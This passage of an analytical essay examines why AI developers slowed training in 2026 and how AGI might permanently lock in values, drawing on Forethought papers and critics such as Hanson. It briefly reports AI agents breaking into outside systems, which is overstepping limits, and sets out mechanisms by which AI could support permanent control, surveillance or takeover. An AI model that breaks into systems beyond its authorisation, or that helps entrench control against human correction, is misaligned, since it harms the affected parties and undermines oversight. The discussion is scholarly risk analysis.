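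Shock is an explanation that fits the dates better, since the summer pauses followed the break-ins within weeks. The two developers known to have paused training were also the two whose agents had broken into outside systems. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his main reasons for calling for a slower pace. But The Straits Times quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the November delay. He may have meant only that there was no new incident. Even so, the delay is weaker evidence for shock than the August pauses.

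The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from that of shock, because the break-ins gave worried employees a stronger argument. The July letter came before Amodei's essay, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning the week the essay came out. Amodei also argues that recruitment spreads good practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is his account of his own strategy, and he has an interest in believing that it works.

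Google is a better test because staff pressure there has both succeeded and failed. Protests in 2018 helped bring about the weapons pledge. In 2024, about 200 employees of Google's AI laboratory signed a letter against military contracts, but the company still removed the pledge the next year. Staff pressure was evidently not enough once Google saw more to gain from military work. However, the two protests differed in size, and Google's managers may also have become less tolerant of dissent.

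The evidence that the prospect of regulation influenced these commitments is mixed. Anthropic gave the lack of regulation as a reason for loosening its policy in February, and by September growing numbers of American lawmakers were calling for new rules. But President Trump was still hostile to such rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his declaration that month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The accord came 17 days after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, so it can't have caused those promises, though both companies may have expected something like it.

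Existing laws provide firmer evidence. By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic kept publishing such plans but dropped its pledge to pause, which those laws didn't require. This is what one would expect if law protects a practice from competition, but Anthropic also had other reasons to publish, such as its reputation.

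A company might restrain itself to shape the rules that follow. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says that rules aimed at the richest developers let those developers write the rules and keep others out. Amodei is asking for much more than a company would need to look responsible, including power for officials to block both training and release, and freedom for states to set stricter rules than Congress does. Such rules would still benefit Anthropic in one respect, by imposing on its rivals a delay that it now bears alone.

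In September Amodei also gave a reason that none of these four explanations covers, that AI had begun to advance much faster. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's policy calls for much stronger precautions once a model can double the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. METR may have used a different baseline, but the two figures are close enough to explain why Anthropic would want better security before training a more capable model. On this account, the company slowed down because the danger had grown, as rivals who can pause and restart do in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

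If restraint was mainly a reaction to the shock of the break-ins, it should fade in 2027 after a few quiet months. If it was a response to growing danger, waits should lengthen as models improve, even without another incident. Outsiders could still mistake one for the other, because they don't hear about every incident promptly. According to Prothom Alo, OpenAI's officials kept quiet about a second episode, in which its agents took over a German website, while they dealt with the aftermath of the first.

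## How a loss could become permanent

In February Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause, and in November it was able to postpone a model, because people inside and outside the company could still change its course. Rulers have often tried to stop this kind of change and have nearly always failed, as Hitler did when his "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years.

### What has ended past regimes

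In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several reasons past regimes failed to last. Outsiders invaded some of them, as the Allies did Nazi Germany and the Spanish did the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century. Outsiders can also undermine a government by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

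Rulers also die, and their successors may want different things. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. New technology can favour new values or help new ideas spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. And people rebel, sometimes with help from the soldiers meant to stop them.

Removing only one of these causes might make little difference. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. The case for permanent lock-in is that AGI could remove all of these causes at about the same time.

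### How AGI could keep values fixed

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They do not claim that people are likely to do so.

Such an institution would have to record its values in enough detail to apply them to new situations. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a recent technology. An AGI system could question the founders at length about hard cases and later answer on their behalf. A computer copy of a founder's brain might also be able to answer new questions, if engineers learn to make one.

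The record would also have to survive. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of an error at any point. If a computer compares three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

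Next, the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued the recorded values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without serious rivals would face an easier problem than today's developers do. Such an institution, tyrannical or not, could use systems no more capable than people and test them for as long as it liked, whereas firms in a race abandon careful testing. It could also accept slow, expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone else to use faster ones.

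Even a well-designed system might change as it learned. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are like that, new experiences could shift them. The institution could guard against this by keeping an untouched copy of the original and consulting it on important decisions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

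The institution could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders, to check that the order didn't affect their answers. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and the institution could reset any whose values had drifted. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could ban it. In the extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress.

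The institution would also have to survive disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. Machines could have a better chance of surviving, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

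Loyal machines could watch for rebels too. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If the price fell tenfold every decade, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues report that past prices fell by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival power on Earth or in space.

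They consider the premises about storage and protection solid, but are less sure about aligning the systems and preventing drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have considered every way values might change. Even tiny risks matter over such long periods. An institution with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year would almost certainly fail within a million years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 9.5 million.

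The argument also depends on an institution already having uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden and colleagues think getting rivals to agree on such an institution would be a much larger obstacle than the expense. AGI might help with this too, because rivals could jointly design a system that embodied their compromise and give it the weapons to enforce it.

### Other ways to keep values in place

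In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds several mechanisms, some of which don't require a world government. For example, a ruler who never died would need no successor. MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. These copies might not have been loyal to him. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could fight one another, since each would want its own happiness.

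People could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, it could stop once each generation is designed to share its parents' opinions. In Bisin and Verdier's model of families, a small minority could grow because some children of the majority adopted its values. If every parent passed on their values, a minority of 10 per cent would stay at 10 per cent forever.

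People might even fix their own values. A believer could choose to be so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind, or choose to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar, for example by making themselves permanently horrified by views their community condemns.

Technological maturity, the point at which people have invented essentially everything they can, would end another source of change, because no new invention could threaten the people in power. Better forecasting would also help them avoid mistakes. MacAskill expects especially bad results if a single person held most of that power. People who seek and win such power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

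Values could also persist among several powers if none could conquer the others. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, attackers might have no new methods left to discover. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. If governments auctioned them instead, the richest bidders at the time would have the advantage. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. The contest for space could therefore begin soon after AGI arrives.

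### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and then use those 20 years to do the same for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone do not make power permanent. Suppose the leaders' first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the last, and they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each term. They would need to survive 17 terms to pass a million years, and their chance of doing so is about 17 per cent. With fixed ten-year terms and the same risk, it would be practically zero. If the terms double and the risk also halves each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, their chance of staying in power forever is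 about 81 per cent.

The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks passing it may already be possible. His example is the American constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries. If the United States were first to build AI far more capable than people, and then based AGI-run institutions on those values, the framers could influence the very distant future.

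Lock-in is also easier to begin if it can happen gradually. Finnveden and colleagues note that a group would not need all the resources or technology at the start, or even have to decide exactly which values to preserve.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the future is equally likely to be good or bad, the variance falls by a third when the odds shift to about 79 to 21 in either direction. His estimate therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty in 2100. It is his own judgement and isn't derived from a model.

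### What the end of a race would fix

*Persistent Path-Dependence* covers the future in general, but the mechanisms it describes matter especially when a race has just changed what people value. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that people will write their values into AGI systems at a particular moment, and that the systems will then fail to keep up as human morality develops. If that moment comes at the end of a race, the systems may preserve whatever values helped someone win.

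In an earlier example, the two firms had a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping their safety test and, once they had dropped it, a 2 per cent chance each year of bringing it back. Now suppose that an AGI system takes charge of safety rules on some future date and makes the current practice permanent. The chance that the firms will test their machines forever depends on the date:

| Years until the practice becomes permanent | If the firms test today | If they don't test today |
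|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 5 | 61% | 8% |
| 20 | 23% | 15% |
| 50 | 17% | 17% |

If lock-in is five years away, firms that still test are almost eight times as likely to end up with the test permanently as firms that have dropped it. Whether a firm tests today makes little difference to that outcome if lock-in is 50 years away.

In this example, delay helps firms that have lost the test a little, but raising their yearly chance of restarting it helps more. Waiting 20 years instead of five raises their overall chance of restarting it from 8 per cent to 15 per cent. Raising the yearly chance from 2 per cent to 10 per cent would give them a 34 per cent overall chance after only five years.

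It may still be possible to buy time. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that the leaders of the United States and China would probably both want to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions. Spying would make it hard for either country to speed up in secret, so each could slow down on the condition that the other did too.

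Finnveden and colleagues think that if one coalition came to dominate at the end of a race, new technology would be unlikely to let a weaker group overtake it merely because that group had different values. The winner could therefore restore the test for good if it still wanted it, or make the loss permanent if it did not.

A winner might have little time to reconsider. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage and to give leaders strong reasons to secure their power during the upheaval. For example, they might install surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, then find that it also protects them from political opponents.

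### Whether anyone could hold values still

Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software has no biological lifespan, but people keep changing it and it still deteriorates. He also argues that immortality wouldn't let anyone take over the world, since immortal beings could keep competing with one another.

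*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to think Hanson may be right about AI. Living things don't keep their values in a separate part of the body or mind, and those values are often inconsistent. On this view, truly intelligent AI systems would have to be about as flexible as living things, and holding many values would help them adapt. An institution that froze its values might then become worse at handling surprises.

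Firms and cities are imperfect evidence, though, because they change partly as new people join them, and no company can bring back its founder in his original state to inspect the current managers. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could reset its systems, and it could tolerate some inflexibility if it had no competitors. This answer is much weaker if rivals survive, so it matters a lot whether one power could come to dominate.

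Hanson is sceptical about that too. He thinks it would come close to being possible only if a single AI system quickly outgrew everyone else, which he considers unlikely. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI makes rapid self-improvement somewhat more plausible. But it falls far short of showing that one system could overtake the world, especially while several developers remain close together. Hanson adds that any power that ruled Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That competition might keep a loss from lasting forever, but the value could still be lost until then.

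Another objection, from social scientists, is that forecasts in which AI gradually takes power away from people treat society as passive. Petr Jedlička makes this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise, and provoke others to organise against them. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters campaigned for rules on AI in 2023. Countries also regulate AI differently, so a value lost in one could survive in another.

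These are good reasons to expect resistance before anyone gains lasting control, but they are less reassuring about what would happen afterwards, because a government with loyal machines might not need the cooperation of workers and soldiers. Jedlička also accepts that early decisions matter, since he expects choices about training data and rules to leave "foundational imprints" on later AI systems.

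In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think writers on lock-in underestimate markets and democracy. Karl Marx saw industrial wealth becoming concentrated and predicted a crisis, but wages rose and democracies built welfare states. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell assets to people who can use them better, inventors find substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib expect the same forces to work in space.

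Their examples are less convincing for a winner that controls the government as well as the market. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the government was more powerful than the company. A firm with the most capable AI and its own army of machines might have no government above it. Owners could still trade star systems, but MacAskill argues that the first allocation would strongly influence the last one. Goldstein and Salib concede that liberal institutions may need radical changes. For example, elections could break down if people could easily copy AI voters.

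### Control that could fix the wrong values

Competition can destroy values, but a power strong enough to control competition could also destroy them. Carlsmith thinks even the best futures would need much control. If agents that value only growth could outcompete everyone else, someone would have to stop people from creating such agents or keep the agents weak. That could require limits on reproduction, new technology, military power and the settlement of space.

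Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. A controller would have to foresee threats and manage conflicts within its own ranks while remaining able to learn. People who want more control usually imagine the version they would like best, but they might get tyranny, or stagnation under rulers who keep all newcomers out.

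Hanson has a similar worry about MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous. He acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, but Hanson thinks he underestimates how dangerous those institutions would be. Competition may eventually make everyone's values alike, but Hanson guesses that this would happen much faster under a central power that could limit competition.

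In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a global government would decay as empires seem to have done. A government that decayed might not preserve anyone's values for long. But unlike past empires, a world government would have no outsiders ready to replace it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think its constitution could last an extremely long time without rival states and with AI to help. The government could perhaps govern badly for much of that time.

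Whether control is worth the risk depends on how the two dangers compare. Suppose unrestrained competition has a 30 per cent chance of permanently destroying an important value. A controller cuts that to 10 per cent, but has a separate 25 per cent chance of locking in bad values. The total risk is then 32.5 per cent, slightly higher than without a controller. If limits on the controller's power reduced that 25 per cent risk to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 19 per cent.

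### Temporary and permanent agreements

A time limit is one way to restrain a controller. MacAskill recommends sunset clauses of perhaps 20 years for major new laws and institutions. The limit could also be a set amount of computation, so that they would come up for review sooner if AI sped everything up. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

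Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, shows how temporary terms can help rivals or partners reach agreement. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He suggests similar caution in space, such as a rule that nobody may claim resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. Some restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's.

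Permanent agreements have an advantage when rivals don't trust each other. MacAskill describes a treaty under which two countries build all their military and police AI systems to obey its terms, and each verifies that the other has done so. This could prevent much of the cheating that has undermined earlier treaties, if inspectors could understand the systems without learning too many secrets. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last "even if both parties came to regret them". If both countries had given up a value during their race, the treaty might make that loss permanent.

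Temporary agreements can fail too, as New START did when it expired. An agreement with a 90 per cent chance of renewal every 20 years has a 59 per cent chance of lasting beyond a century. Rivals could instead leave out the expiry date but let a broad majority amend the terms. Supporters of restraint then wouldn't have to win a vote every 20 years, and the parties could still correct mistakes. Whichever they choose, the people who enforce the agreement should not control its renewal or amendment. Otherwise they could use a 10-year mandate to extend their own authority by 20 years, and then by 40.

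A permanent ban makes most sense where a single lapse could be fatal, as with a weapon that could destroy civilisation. For most other choices, a temporary ban is easier to correct. For example, a country that regretted a 20-year ban on claiming other star systems could send spacecraft when the ban ended, but it might have no way to catch spacecraft it regretted sending.
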